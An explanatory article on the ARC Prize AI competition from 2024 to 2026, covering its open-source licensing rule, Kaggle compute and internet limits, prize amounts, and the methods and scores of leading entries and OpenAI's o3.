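# The ARC Prize competition rules: open-source requirement, compute limits and the grand prize, 2024 to 2026

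## The 2024 launch: the contest, its rules and the reasons given

ARC Prize is an annual artificial intelligence competition that awards money for open-source programs that can solve ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles that are fairly easy for people but were very hard for AI systems for years. François Chollet, the engineer who wrote the machine-learning library Keras, published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. He and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the automation company Zapier, launched the prize on 11 June 2024 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle runs all entries on the same hardware, with a time limit and no internet connection, and teams must open-source their code to receive prize money. For two years nobody won the grand prize, which required a score of 85%. In the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed that mark on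 a second, harder set of puzzles.

### The puzzles

An ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns each input into its output, and then one more input. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the missing output. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a toy example with 2×2 grids, using numbers for colours. In the first pair, the input has a 1 in the top-left cell and 0 everywhere else, and the output has a 1 in all four cells. In the second pair, a single 4 becomes four 4s, and in the third, a single 6 becomes four 6s. The test input has an 8 at bottom right. The answer is four 8s, although no example contained an 8 and no example input had a coloured cell in that corner.

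The real tasks work the same way, with grids of up to 30×30 cells and ten colours. An answer gets credit only if its shape and every cell match the solution, so a 900-cell answer with one wrong cell gets none. In 2024, an entry could submit two answers for each test grid and got credit if either matched, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024).

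Chollet published 400 training tasks and 400 harder evaluation tasks, with answers. He kept another 100 private, and this private evaluation set decides the prizes. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, an interview from about four weeks after the launch, Knoop said that the 2024 contest used exactly the same private tasks as the contests of 2020, 2022 and 2023. The organisers added a semi-private set of 100 tasks in mid-2024 to check the scores of closed commercial models, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the harder puzzles. These tasks are also unpublished, but testing a commercial model means sending them to the company that runs it, which could in principle recover them from its logs.

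### What happened to a submission

A team could build its program anywhere, with no limit on training. It then uploaded a notebook (a document of runnable code) to Kaggle, together with the trained weights of any model the program needed. Kaggle ran the notebook without internet access for at most 12 hours, on a single P100, an ageing Nvidia graphics processor, or on one of the permitted alternatives. The program received the 100 private tasks for the first time during this run and could use them in any way, including to train its model further on their example pairs. Kaggle compared the program's answers with the solutions and posted the percentage correct on the leaderboard.

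Twelve hours for 100 tasks allows 7.2 minutes a task. Chollet and colleagues value a run at roughly $10, or about ten cents a task, though other estimates from the time differ a good deal. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Knoop for The Cognitive Revolution, assumed a P100 bought for $300 and used for two years, added three kilowatt-hours of electricity, and got about $1 a run. Knoop, thinking of what a cloud company would charge, said $20 or $30. The budget is small by any of these estimates. Labenz reckoned that one cent would buy about 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) from the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, which was about the largest model that would fit in the P100's memory. At that rate, ten cents would buy about half a million.

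The previous contest gave entrants five hours on a weaker processor. In an update the day after the launch, the organisers said they had doubled the compute because the entry that set the 34% record in 2023 had used all five hours (ARC Prize, 2024). A month later, Knoop said that the leading entries were again using all the time they had.

### The prizes and the licence

Accounts of the 2024 grand prize differ because the organisers raised it from $500,000 to $600,000 during the contest. On launch day Knoop told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the first team to reach 85% would get $500,000, and he promised to "up the prize" if the benchmark survived three months. By the autumn ARC Prize was offering $600,000 on its homepage. It has since given that figure for 2024, and it described the 2025 grand prize of $700,000 as an increase of $100,000.

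The progress prizes went to the year's best work whether or not anyone reached 85%. Their total grew from $100,000 to $125,000, and the extra money went to papers. ARC Prize later listed the awards for the five best scores as $25,000, $10,000 and three of $5,000. The three best papers earned $50,000, $20,000 and $5,000.

To collect any of this, a team had to put its code and methods into the public domain. Under the more exact 2025 wording, a team must release whatever it wrote itself on terms such as CC0 or MIT-0, which let anyone reuse the work without crediting the author. Parts that other people wrote need only an open-source licence that allows sharing, such as Apache-2.0 or GPLv3, because a team cannot give away rights it does not own.

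Pretrained language models fit awkwardly into this scheme. Llama 3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, but Meta does not release the training data, and its licence contains restrictions that the usual definition of open source excludes. One reader of the 2024 rules complained that they were unclear about whether entries could include such a model. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* named Llama 3 as allowed on Kaggle, and Knoop agreed in his interview that entrants could use pretrained models if they held an appropriate licence. But the organisers called Llama 3 "open source", which strictly it is not. Entrants knew they could use Llama 3 but had to guess about other downloadable models with different licence conditions.

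### The ban on internet access

The organisers said the most common complaint on launch day was about the limits on compute and internet access. The arguments for the two limits differ, and the case for the internet ban is much stronger.

ARC Prize said its reasons were to reduce cheating and contamination and to increase confidence in the scores. Contamination means that a model was trained on the test material or something close to it. The public tasks are on GitHub, a code-sharing site whose contents AI companies use to train their models. Knoop suspected that the answers did less harm than the many programs people had written to solve the public tasks and posted online. The private tasks avoid both problems as long as they stay private, but a program with an internet connection could send them anywhere, most obviously to the servers of the company whose model it was using. Because the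 organisers used the same 100 tasks year after year, a single leak would have damaged every later contest too.

The ban on internet access meant that nobody could enter with GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, the strongest models at the time, since their makers offer them only online. Within about a week of the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had tried the puzzles with GPT-4o. He had the model write around 8,000 small Python programs for each puzzle, kept the ones that reproduced the examples, and chose the answer by a vote among their outputs. This solved half of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. The method was ineligible because it needed internet access and exceeded the compute limit, using over a thousand times more computation per puzzle than earlier work.

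In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Greenblatt argued that excluding the best models and restricting computation so tightly made the prize worse. He was concerned that these rules would reduce advance warning of what AI could do. If a method can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour, it will probably cost far less within a few years, and a contest open only to cheap methods will reveal that ability late.

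### Does efficiency justify the compute limit?

The organisers defended the compute limit mainly by citing Chollet's definition of general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. By that definition, a program that tries every conceivable rule until one fits is not intelligent, however well it scores. ARC-AGI is vulnerable to this kind of search. A programmer can write a small language of grid operations (rotate, mirror, recolour) and have a computer work through the combinations, and ARC Prize conceded that for the owner of a data centre this "wouldn't even be that expensive".

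Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy, took a similar view in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). She compared the puzzles to chess, where computers search enormous numbers of positions while strong human players search little because they understand the position. She doubted that Greenblatt's method did any abstraction.

This is a decent argument for having some limit. It doesn't necessarily justify 12 hours on a P100, and the organisers hardly claimed that it did. They said they did not know how much computation the puzzles required, that Kaggle imposed constraints of its own, and that they had to "pick a starting line somewhere". Knoop added that Kaggle was donating the machines. On launch day, Chollet even suggested a separate track that would run an entry for 24 hours on an H100, a chip roughly ten times as fast.

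The rule also restricts something different from what the definition describes. The passage from Chollet's 2019 paper that the organisers quoted in their defence is about reaching high skill "using little experience and priors", which means learning from little information. The Kaggle rule limits computation during the test but not training beforehand, as Knoop confirmed when Labenz asked. A team could therefore train a model on millions of artificial puzzles, hoping that some would resemble the hidden ones. Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would regard such training as cheating, but the team could still finish well within the 12-hour limit. Knoop answered that humans had a long training run too, and that a fair account would have to include the energy spent over all of our evolution. That may be so, but then the contest was not measuring efficiency in Chollet's sense for either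 humans or models.

Compute limits also did not keep brute force out of the earlier contests. The 2020 entrants relied on it, and by Chollet and colleagues' count their combined solutions covered 49% of the private tasks. Brute force got no further mostly because the number of candidate rules multiplies with every added step, so even a large compute budget helps little.

Greenblatt gained about three percentage points each time he doubled the number of programs, so ten times the computation would add about ten points. He estimated that 70% would take around two million programs a puzzle. Extrapolating his figures to 85% gives roughly a hundred million, more than ten thousand times what he used. An estimate that far beyond his data is unreliable, and his programs came from a language model rather than blind search, which presumably does worse. Still, it seems the organisers could have allowed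 a dollar a task instead of ten cents without letting brute force win the prize.

A comparison with people gives no reason to choose this particular limit either. The rule allowed the machine ten cents' worth of computing over 7.2 minutes, while a person paid $15 an hour would cost $1.80 for the same time, so the rule was much stricter than human parity in money. It was looser in energy, since the P100 would use about 30 watt-hours in that time and a human brain two or three.

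Chollet had a simpler argument, which seems better. There were only 100 tasks, all simple, and several minutes of computing is quite a lot for a simple task. Knoop bet that a model of seven billion parameters and 10,000 lines of code would be enough to reach 85%. A contest can test these predictions. The efficiency argument supports capping the cost of a run, or at least publishing it, but the actual figure was based on what Kaggle could provide.

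### The size of the prize and the choice of 85%

Many people pointed out that a million dollars is very little for a discovery that might lead to artificial general intelligence. The organisers replied that they ran a nonprofit and wanted publicity for the problem, which a modest sum could do much to attract. If somebody solved ARC-AGI and kept the method secret, the organisers would keep the prize open until someone else reproduced the work in public. Knoop expected that to happen quickly, because other people start looking for a solution once they know one is possible.

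This covers what would happen to the money, but it does little to reduce the temptation to keep a solution secret. Knoop had seen company founders joke on Twitter about a $10 million salary for anyone who brought them a solution and did not share it. The timing of the rule made secrecy easier, because a team could see its score before deciding whether to share its solution. The organisers checked eligibility only at the end of the contest, working down the leaderboard until they had five willing teams.

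Other critics said that beating ARC-AGI would not matter, because AI had already solved many toy problems with little wider effect. ARC Prize answered that any general intelligence would be able to solve the puzzles, but admitted that a system could solve them without being generally intelligent. Mitchell, who admires the benchmark, was not convinced that it would lead to general intelligence and disliked the "AGI" in its new name. She was more worried that a $500,000 prize would lead people to pursue whatever raised the score, and suggested continually changing the hidden tasks.

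The organisers launched the contest with an 85% threshold and the mistaken claim that this was the average human score on the public evaluation set. Within a day, a reader pointed out that nobody had measured that average. The number came from a 2021 New York University study which, as Mitchell describes it, gave 40 tasks from the easier training set to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. On average, about 84% of them got each task right. Knoop took the blame and corrected the website. He added that the organisers had considered thresholds as high as 95 to 100%, that their choice was "somewhat arbitrary", and that they wanted a score high enough to count as a solution but low enough to allow for flaws in the tasks.

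The correction also included the statement that humans can solve 100% of the tasks. This is true in the sense that people had checked every task by hand, but any one person might not solve them all. Greenblatt guessed that typical Mechanical Turk workers would solve about 70% of the public evaluation tasks. If he was right, the grand prize required rather more than the average human performance that the organisers first thought it represented.

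### ARC-AGI-Pub

The organisers opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for people who wanted to try the closed models. It allowed internet access and any amount of hardware, and replaced the time limit with a spending limit of $10,000, a thousand times the value of a Kaggle run. Labenz divided the limit by 100 tasks and got $100 per task. Dividing it by all 500 tasks, 400 public and 100 semi-private, gives $20.

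The leaderboard ranked systems by their score on the public evaluation tasks, which might have leaked into training data. The organisers therefore also ran each high-scoring system on the semi-private set and published both scores, along with the code. They set up a $150,000 fund for these checks. A team that beat the existing record by at least one percentage point could claim back up to $2,500 of the cost of its verification run, and the organisers hoped that the gap between $2,500 and $10,000 would encourage teams to make their programs cheaper to run.

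The first pairs of scores under this design were harder to interpret than expected. The program that won the 2020 contest scored 39% on the public tasks but only 17% on the semi-private ones. It worked by search and contained no language model, so training on GitHub cannot explain the drop, though its author may have fitted it too closely to the public tasks. Greenblatt's system, built on a model that had very probably been trained on GitHub data, scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones. With 100 tasks, chance alone moves a score of around 40% by about five points either way, so such close agreement is partly luck, but chance does not explain a drop of 22 points. The organisers concluded that the public set was probably easier than the private one, and said they would calibrate the sets properly in a future version of the benchmark.

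ARC-AGI-Pub partly met the demand for access. Anyone could now find out what the strongest models could do, which addressed most of Greenblatt's point about advance warning, but a system that used them could not win a prize. ARC Prize expected successes there to carry over to Kaggle, because people who had seen a result at $10,000 would look for a way to get it for $10. The largest success came that December, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% at the $10,000 limit, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces.

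## The first results, late 2024: a withheld solution and a score outside the rules

The first contest closed on 10 November 2024 with the grand prize unclaimed. ARC Prize (2024) counted 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries, and said the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, won nothing because it did not publish its code. First place and $25,000 went to a team called the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%, a difference of two tasks out of 100.

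### MindsAI keeps its code

ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) gave deadlines of 12 November for teams to submit papers and 24 November for them to open-source their solutions. In the meantime, Kaggle and ARC Prize verified the leading entries. The organisers planned to announce the winners on 6 December.

This gave every team two weeks to decide whether to publish after learning its score. MindsAI therefore knew that keeping its code private would mean giving up $25,000. In principle, it would also lose its place on the leaderboard, which ARC Prize reserved for open-source entries. MindsAI gave up the money, but the organisers still reported the team's 55.5% as the year's best result, so it kept most of the credit. The 2025 rules removed this option by requiring teams to publish before they received their final scores.

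The organisers blamed the incentives. At least seven well-funded startups had changed their plans to work on the puzzles, and ARC Prize conceded that paying for open source was "not quite compatible" with such teams, citing MindsAI as evidence. MindsAI's own explanation may differ.

It's unclear how much the public lost. MindsAI's main technique was test-time training, in which a program trains its model further during the run, on the example pairs of the hidden tasks. Jack Cole, who led the team, had already suggested this for ARC-AGI, and other entrants used it too. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, June 2025) describes the team's version. One of their models solved 5% of the private tasks unaided, 13% when it answered rotated and reflected copies of each task and took a vote, and 39% when they added test-time training. They report 58% for their best version,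 slightly more than the official figure. So the team explained its method, but seven months late, and other teams could not build on the top-scoring program.

### How the ARChitects used their 12 hours

The ARChitects' model had eight billion parameters. The team used Kaggle's option of two T4 graphics processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each. In the usual 16-bit format, the parameters alone would have filled the memory of one processor. According to *The LLM ARChitect*, the team made the model fit by storing each parameter in four bits and training a much smaller set of added weights instead of retraining all the parameters. They also cut the model's vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64, with one token for each grid cell.

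The team did most of the training before the upload, when the rules set no limit on it. They used a single H100 to train the prize-winning model on about 370,000 examples, made by rotating, recolouring and reshuffling public puzzles and imitations of them. Many came from a puzzle generator published by Michael Hodel, who in 2024 was a member of MindsAI, the team that withheld its solution.

Once the notebook was running offline, it went through three stages:

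1. It divided the 100 hidden tasks between the two processors and trained a copy of the model on each half. The model practised producing the example outputs, whose answers it had, on many altered copies of each task. This took about 5 hours and 20 minutes.
2. It generated candidate answers. A language model writes a grid one cell at a time and assigns a probability to each possible colour. The program followed every branch whose combined probability stayed above a cutoff and dropped the rest. With a cutoff of 20%, at most four complete grids can survive from one view of a task. The program repeated the search on rotated and recoloured versions, because the model sometimes missed a pattern in one orientation and saw it in another.
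3. It chose two answers to submit. For each candidate, the model calculated how probable the answer was in each of several altered versions of the task, and the program multiplied these probabilities together. A wrong answer that looked plausible from one angle usually looked poor from another, and a single low probability drags down the whole product.

A later paper, *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025), measured what each part contributed, using a somewhat different version on the 400 public evaluation tasks. The model scored 18.3% after its initial training and 44.5% with test-time training. Taking answers from 16 altered versions of each task raised the score to 62.5%, multiplying the probabilities raised it to 67.6%, and the branching search raised it to 71.6%. The paper estimated the running cost at about two cents a task on a rented consumer graphics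 card, excluding the initial training, which took 98 hours on an H100 for this version. If an H100 is ten times as fast as a P100, that training used as much computation as about 80 full Kaggle runs.

The ARChitects also trained a better model on more data, but its run finished after the deadline. It scored 56.5%, one percentage point above MindsAI.

### Did a thousand times the budget help?

Scores on ARC-AGI-Pub, the leaderboard open to commercial models, ended up close to those on Kaggle.

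| Kaggle, private set | Score | ARC-AGI-Pub, semi-private set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI (unpublished) | 55.5% | Jeremy Berman, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6% |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% | MIT and Cornell team | 47.5% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | Ryan Greenblatt, using GPT-4o | 43% |
| alijs | 40% | o1-preview, unaided | 18% |
| William Wu; PoohAI | 37% each | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unaided | 14% |

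Greenblatt's entry was a smaller version of his June experiment, with 2,048 programs a task instead of about 8,000, according to ARC Prize. GPT-4o unaided scored 5% on the same tasks. In the June experiment, a second step had raised his score from 37% to 50%. In this step, the model received the output of its most promising programs and tried to correct them. He estimated in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that without it he would have needed 100,000 programs a task. Developing the method cost him around $40,000.

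*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (Berman, 2024) describes extending the correction step over several generations. Berman had Claude write Python functions, scored them on the example pairs, and asked for improved versions of the best ones, up to 500 functions a task. Sometimes he showed the model several functions that had solved different examples, to preserve useful ideas in functions that had low overall scores.

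The organisers were surprised that the two leaderboards stayed so close even though one allowed 1,000 times the computing budget. The budget per task was only 200 times larger, because an ARC-AGI-Pub run covered five times as many tasks. Entrants also did not necessarily have the full $10,000 to spend. Berman, for example, had $3,000 of donated credit for his experiments.

The comparison shows that the Kaggle rules had not left the contest far behind the best public work. Access to GPT-4o or Claude did not prove decisive in the five months after June. The MIT and Cornell team used test-time training on its own models, much as the Kaggle leaders did, and had far more computation available, but it still scored below the ARChitects.

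Comparing Kaggle with ARC-AGI-Pub is a poor test of how much computation mattered, because nobody ran the same program under both compute limits, the two test sets may differ in difficulty, and ARC-AGI-Pub had only a handful of serious entrants. Within each method, more computation clearly helped. At Greenblatt's rate of three points for each doubling, a limit 200 times smaller would have lowered his score by about 23 points. The ARChitects found that their eight-billion-parameter model beat a three-billion-parameter one by nine points on 100 public tasks, and they expected larger models to do better still. They also dropped separate training for each task because the small gain was not worth the time. The compute limit therefore lowered the scores of the best Kaggle entrants, who made up for it by training on puzzles beforehand, which most ARC-AGI-Pub entrants did not do.

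### OpenAI's o3

The near-tie lasted until 20 December 2024, when OpenAI and ARC Prize announced the results of o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize had tested it at two settings that OpenAI chose, with six and 1,024 attempts at each task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the scores and the number of tokens used. The costs below are based on the price that ARC Prize adopted a year later, $80 per million tokens.

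| Test set | Attempts per task | Score | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | $2,680 | $27 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| Public, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | about $8,900 | about $22 |
| Public, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | $760,000 | $1,900 |

Other accounts give very different costs for the same runs, because o3 had no price when ARC Prize tested it. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677 for the cheaper public run. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of a much more expensive model, which raised the costs tenfold, so *ARC-AGI-2* estimates $200 and $20,000 a task. The $66,772 that ARC Prize still lists for the cheaper public run seems to be left over from that period.

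Whether the two cheaper runs together fit within the $10,000 limit depends on the token price used. At the original prices they cost about $8,700, and o3 took first place on ARC-AGI-Pub. At $80 per million tokens they would have cost about $11,600. The 1,024-attempt runs were far over at either price, and ARC Prize lifted the limit to allow them.

Several rules kept o3 from winning the grand prize, any one of which would have been enough:

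- Entries had to run without internet access, and o3 ran on OpenAI's servers.
- Entries had to finish within 12 hours on Kaggle's processors. Even the cheaper semi-private run cost over 250 times the $10 or so that a Kaggle run was worth.
- Winners had to release their code and methods, and OpenAI released neither for o3.
- The qualifying score had to come from the private evaluation set, which o3 never attempted.
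- Entries had closed on 10 November, nearly six weeks earlier.

The cheaper setting also fell short of 85%. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training tasks, but this didn't break the rules, since Kaggle entrants trained on the public tasks too.

### Had somebody earned the prize?

The organisers had picked 85% as a score high enough to count as a solution. OpenAI's system scored 87.5% on unpublished tasks, and ARC Prize called the result "a genuine breakthrough". If the prize was for showing that a machine could solve the puzzles, OpenAI had arguably done that, and the organisers were withholding $600,000 because of how the system ran and who owned it. A reader of Greenblatt's post had predicted that the strongest systems might reach a high score a year or more before any that were allowed to enter.

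ARC Prize responded that it would keep the competition running until somebody created "a high-efficiency, open-source solution scoring 85%". Those conditions had been in the rules since June, and OpenAI had not entered. The prize money probably would not have influenced the company, since at $80 per million tokens the two 1,024-attempt runs cost about $1.2 million, twice the grand prize. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the same tasks.

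The case for requiring openness became stronger in April 2025, when OpenAI released a model under the name o3. The company confirmed that this was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested, and that users would not get the same amount of computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered too few tasks to receive a score. People outside OpenAI could not buy or inspect the system that had scored 87.5%, or repeat its result, whereas anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the ARChitects' program.

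I think most readers of the rules would agree that the organisers were right not to pay the prize for o3's score. But the score undermined ARC Prize's claim, made two weeks earlier, that the unclaimed prize was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". An unclaimed prize is evidence only about the people and methods that the rules allow. The rules excluded the companies with the most computation and the strongest models, and one of those companies achieved the first score above 85%.

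According to ARC Prize, a large ensemble of the open, low-compute Kaggle entries could reach 81% on the private set, which was closer to the target than the best single score. The ensemble would have exceeded the compute limit, but the entrants collectively already had methods for most of the tasks.

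## 2025: publication before scoring, more compute and a second year without a grand prize

The second contest ran from 26 March to 3 November 2025, with harder puzzles, new hardware and stricter publication rules. ARC Prize (2025) counted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. NVARC, a team of two Nvidia researchers, came first with 24.03%, so the grand prize for reaching 85% again went unclaimed.

### Harder puzzles and a separate final test

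ARC-AGI-2 replaced the original puzzles, partly because brute-force search could solve many of them. The organisers removed every evaluation task that any entry had solved in the 2020 contest. They also wrote new tasks in which several rules interact or a rule works differently depending on context. In one public task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into a hole of the same shape. The ARChitects' program, which had won in 2024 with 53.5%, solved about 3% of the new tasks.

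The old evaluation sets had also differed in difficulty, which made their scores hard to compare. This time, *ARC-AGI-2* reports, the organisers tested candidate tasks on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved. They divided the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets of 120 each, so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. The 85% threshold stayed, although the average participant solved only 60% of the tasks, according to figures ARC Prize (2025) gave at the launch.

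The third problem was that the old contests had reused the same 100 private tasks. The organisers estimated that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them. One score reveals very little, but a team that changes its program and resubmits it learns whether the change helped on the hidden tasks. Over thousands of attempts, programs can become fitted to those tasks. In 2025, the live leaderboard therefore showed scores on the semi-private set, and the organisers released scores on the private set once, after the contest closed.

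| Team | Live score, semi-private set | Final score, private set | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | $25,000 |
| Giotto.ai | 27.08% | none listed | none |
| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% | $10,000 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | $5,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | $5,000 |
| Lonnie | not in the top five | 6.67% | $5,000 |

NVARC's live score comes from an early version of NVIDIA's announcement, and the others come from an ARC Prize leaderboard snapshot that does not yet include NVARC. The organisers expected a program's scores on the two sets to differ by less than a point if nobody had overfitted. All four teams with both scores did worse on the private set, by three points on average. With 120 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score of 25% by four points, so no single drop is strong evidence of overfitting. But a team that keeps whichever version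 did best on the live leaderboard will tend to pick one that was partly lucky, so its score on the separate final test, which corrects for that luck, will usually be lower.

### Publishing before the final score

MindsAI had given up its 2024 prize by keeping its code private after seeing its score. Under the new rule, teams had to open-source their programs before they received their private scores. MindsAI did so this time and took third place, though the rule may not be why it changed its mind.

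Teams could still estimate their final score under this rule, because they knew their semi-private score throughout the contest and the organisers had worked to make the two sets equally difficult. A team with 90% on the live leaderboard would have been fairly sure of passing 85% on the private set, and could still have decided to sell its program instead of publishing it, but it would have had no official final score to advertise.

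Giotto.ai, a Swiss company, may have made a choice of this kind, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Bobokhonov, one of its researchers, says on his website that the team placed second out of 1,456, with 27.08% against the leader's 27.64%. The company is not among the final winners, and ARC Prize's results announcement does not mention it. A poor private score is an unlikely explanation for its absence, since Giotto would have had to fall from 27% to below 6.53% to miss fifth place. Failing to publish its code in time would have made it ineligible, which fits the known facts, but this is a guess.

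*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) publicly describes Giotto's method in detail, covering the program, its training data and its settings.

### The prizes

The grand prize rose to $700,000. The organisers would divide it among up to five of the best teams scoring above 85%, or carry it over to the next contest if no team did. They set aside another $175,000 for prizes to be announced later. If a team won the grand prize before all of that money had been announced as prizes, the organisers would add the rest to the grand prize.

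The progress prizes totalled $125,000. The organisers paid $50,000 for scores and $75,000 for papers, as stated on ARC Prize's competition page, although the launch post had given the amounts the other way round. The best five scores and best three papers earned the same sums as in 2024. The organisers received 90 papers, up from 47, and added five runner-up awards of $2,500 each.

### What did a run cost?

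Each entry ran for up to 12 hours on four L4 graphics processors, computing time that the organisers valued at about $50. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this as a $50 budget for 120 tasks, which works out at $0.42 a task. The results announcement gives NVARC's cost as $0.20 a task.

The two figures differ because a run covered both hidden sets. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues report that their program had to process 240 tasks in its 12 hours, and $50 divided by 240 is $0.21. They discovered the number of tasks by accident, after running the program on only half of them. Their score rose from 7.08% to 12.08% when they ran it on all 240. The lower figure is better because dividing by 120 assigns the whole run's cost to half of its tasks.

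The organisers called the new hardware a doubling of the 2024 compute. At the launch they listed the 2024 winner's cost as $0.25 a task, or $25 for 100 tasks, which is half the $50 budget for a 2025 run. Their technical report had valued a 2024 run at $10, which would make the increase fivefold. But a 2025 run had 2.4 times as many tasks, so on the launch figures the budget per task fell slightly, from 25 cents to 21, while the puzzles became larger and more complicated. The time per task fell from 7.2 minutes to three, although with four processors working in parallel each task could have 12 minutes of processor time.

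The competition page also set a limit of about $2.50 a task for the grand prize. This allows $600 for 240 tasks, 12 times the value of a Kaggle run, so any program that could finish on Kaggle's machines easily met the condition. The figure may come from a comparison with people. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $17 a task, mostly to get them to turn up, but believed that people could do the work for $2 to $5.

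### NVARC's work before the upload

The compute limit did not cover work done before the run, and NVARC, the winning team, did much of its work then. According to NVIDIA, long chains of reasoning and other demanding methods did not fit into Kaggle's runtime, so the team moved "all complex reasoning offline". It used a series of increasingly strong open-weight models to break puzzles down into concepts and generate new puzzles in stages. The program that ran on Kaggle then only had to recognise patterns and adapt them to the hidden tasks.

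Sorokin and Puget report in *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025* that this preparation produced 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented ones. The team used them to train a model with four billion parameters, half the size of the ARChitects' 2024 model. The final program combined an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 solution with a much smaller network of a different kind, described below.

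Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor the team's code repository gives the cost of the preparation. The $0.20 per task covers only the final run, so it is not evidence that the whole method was cheap.

Giotto's paper gives a better idea of the scale. The company generated over 2.3 million synthetic tasks for a model of only 200 million parameters, and its training and experiments took thousands of hours of H100 time. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, even 2,000 hours would come to $4,000, the value of 80 Kaggle runs. Much of the team's progress also came from this unmetered stage. Three changes to the training before the upload raised its live score from 12.08% to 27.08%:

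- The team went on training long after the model had memorised its examples, because a model sometimes begins to generalise only then. This brought the score to 19.86%.
- It presented grids in two different reading orders, so that the model would depend less on the layout, and reached 25%.
- It had the model fill in missing parts of grids as well as solve whole puzzles, which added the last two points.

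However, the program did more than recall what it had practised. On 177 puzzles that the team had made by hand, it scored 46% with test-time training and 14% without it. Learning during the run therefore accounted for most of its score, though the model first needed millions of practice puzzles.

NVARC, the 2025 winner, provides stronger support for the open-source rule. It built directly on the code that the ARChitects, who received $25,000 as the 2024 winner, had to publish. Giotto, the other of the two strongest teams in 2025, also adapted the ARChitects' way of choosing between answers.

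### Small networks and the paper prizes

Two of the three main paper prizes went to papers on very small neural networks. The judges gave equal weight to six criteria, including the Kaggle score, novelty, theory and how well the idea might work elsewhere, so a paper with a new idea and a modest score could win.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won $50,000 for the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters, less than one five-hundredth as many as NVARC's main model. The network starts with a rough answer and a set of working notes. It revises the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the notes themselves, and then uses the revised notes to update the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the organisers' 2025 technical report. NVARC based its second component on this design.

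A small network can still take a lot of compute to train. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde estimates that training recent models of this type takes several H100s several days. mvakde was promoting a cheaper model, but if the estimate is right, the Tiny Recursive Model took at least as much H100 time as the 98 hours that the ARChitects reported for a model a thousand times larger.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, won third prize with little computation. It has only 76,000 parameters and isn't trained before the run. For each puzzle, the program creates a new network with random settings and trains it on that puzzle alone to find the most compact description of the grids. The idea is that a short description has probably captured the rule. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card. CompressARC scored at least 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

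Of the methods here, CompressARC comes closest to Chollet's idea of efficiency, but it is poorly suited to Kaggle's compute limit. At 20 minutes each, 240 puzzles would take 80 hours of processor time, and a Kaggle run allowed 48. If an L4 is about as fast as the gaming card, the program would have to cut its training short or work on several puzzles at once. Unlike NVARC, which could do most of its learning beforehand, CompressARC had to do all of it during the run.

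Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer won second prize for a paper in which a larger language model wrote programs to solve the puzzles and then trained on its own attempts. The method reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

### Commercial systems and ARC Prize Verified

ARC Prize announced its testing programme, ARC Prize Verified, on 4 November 2025, the day after Kaggle entries closed. Companies had started to quote ARC-AGI scores to launch products and startups to raise money, but they chose their own tasks and prompts, so nobody could properly compare the results. Under the programme, ARC Prize recognises only scores from its own testing on hidden tasks.

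The foundation also recruited academics to audit its testing. One of the first four was Melanie Mitchell, who had criticised the prize in 2024. In the same announcement, the foundation welcomed five AI labs as donors. It said that donations would not affect its testing and that the donors had accepted its standard policy. But it was now taking money from the industry whose models it tests, which makes an outside audit more necessary.

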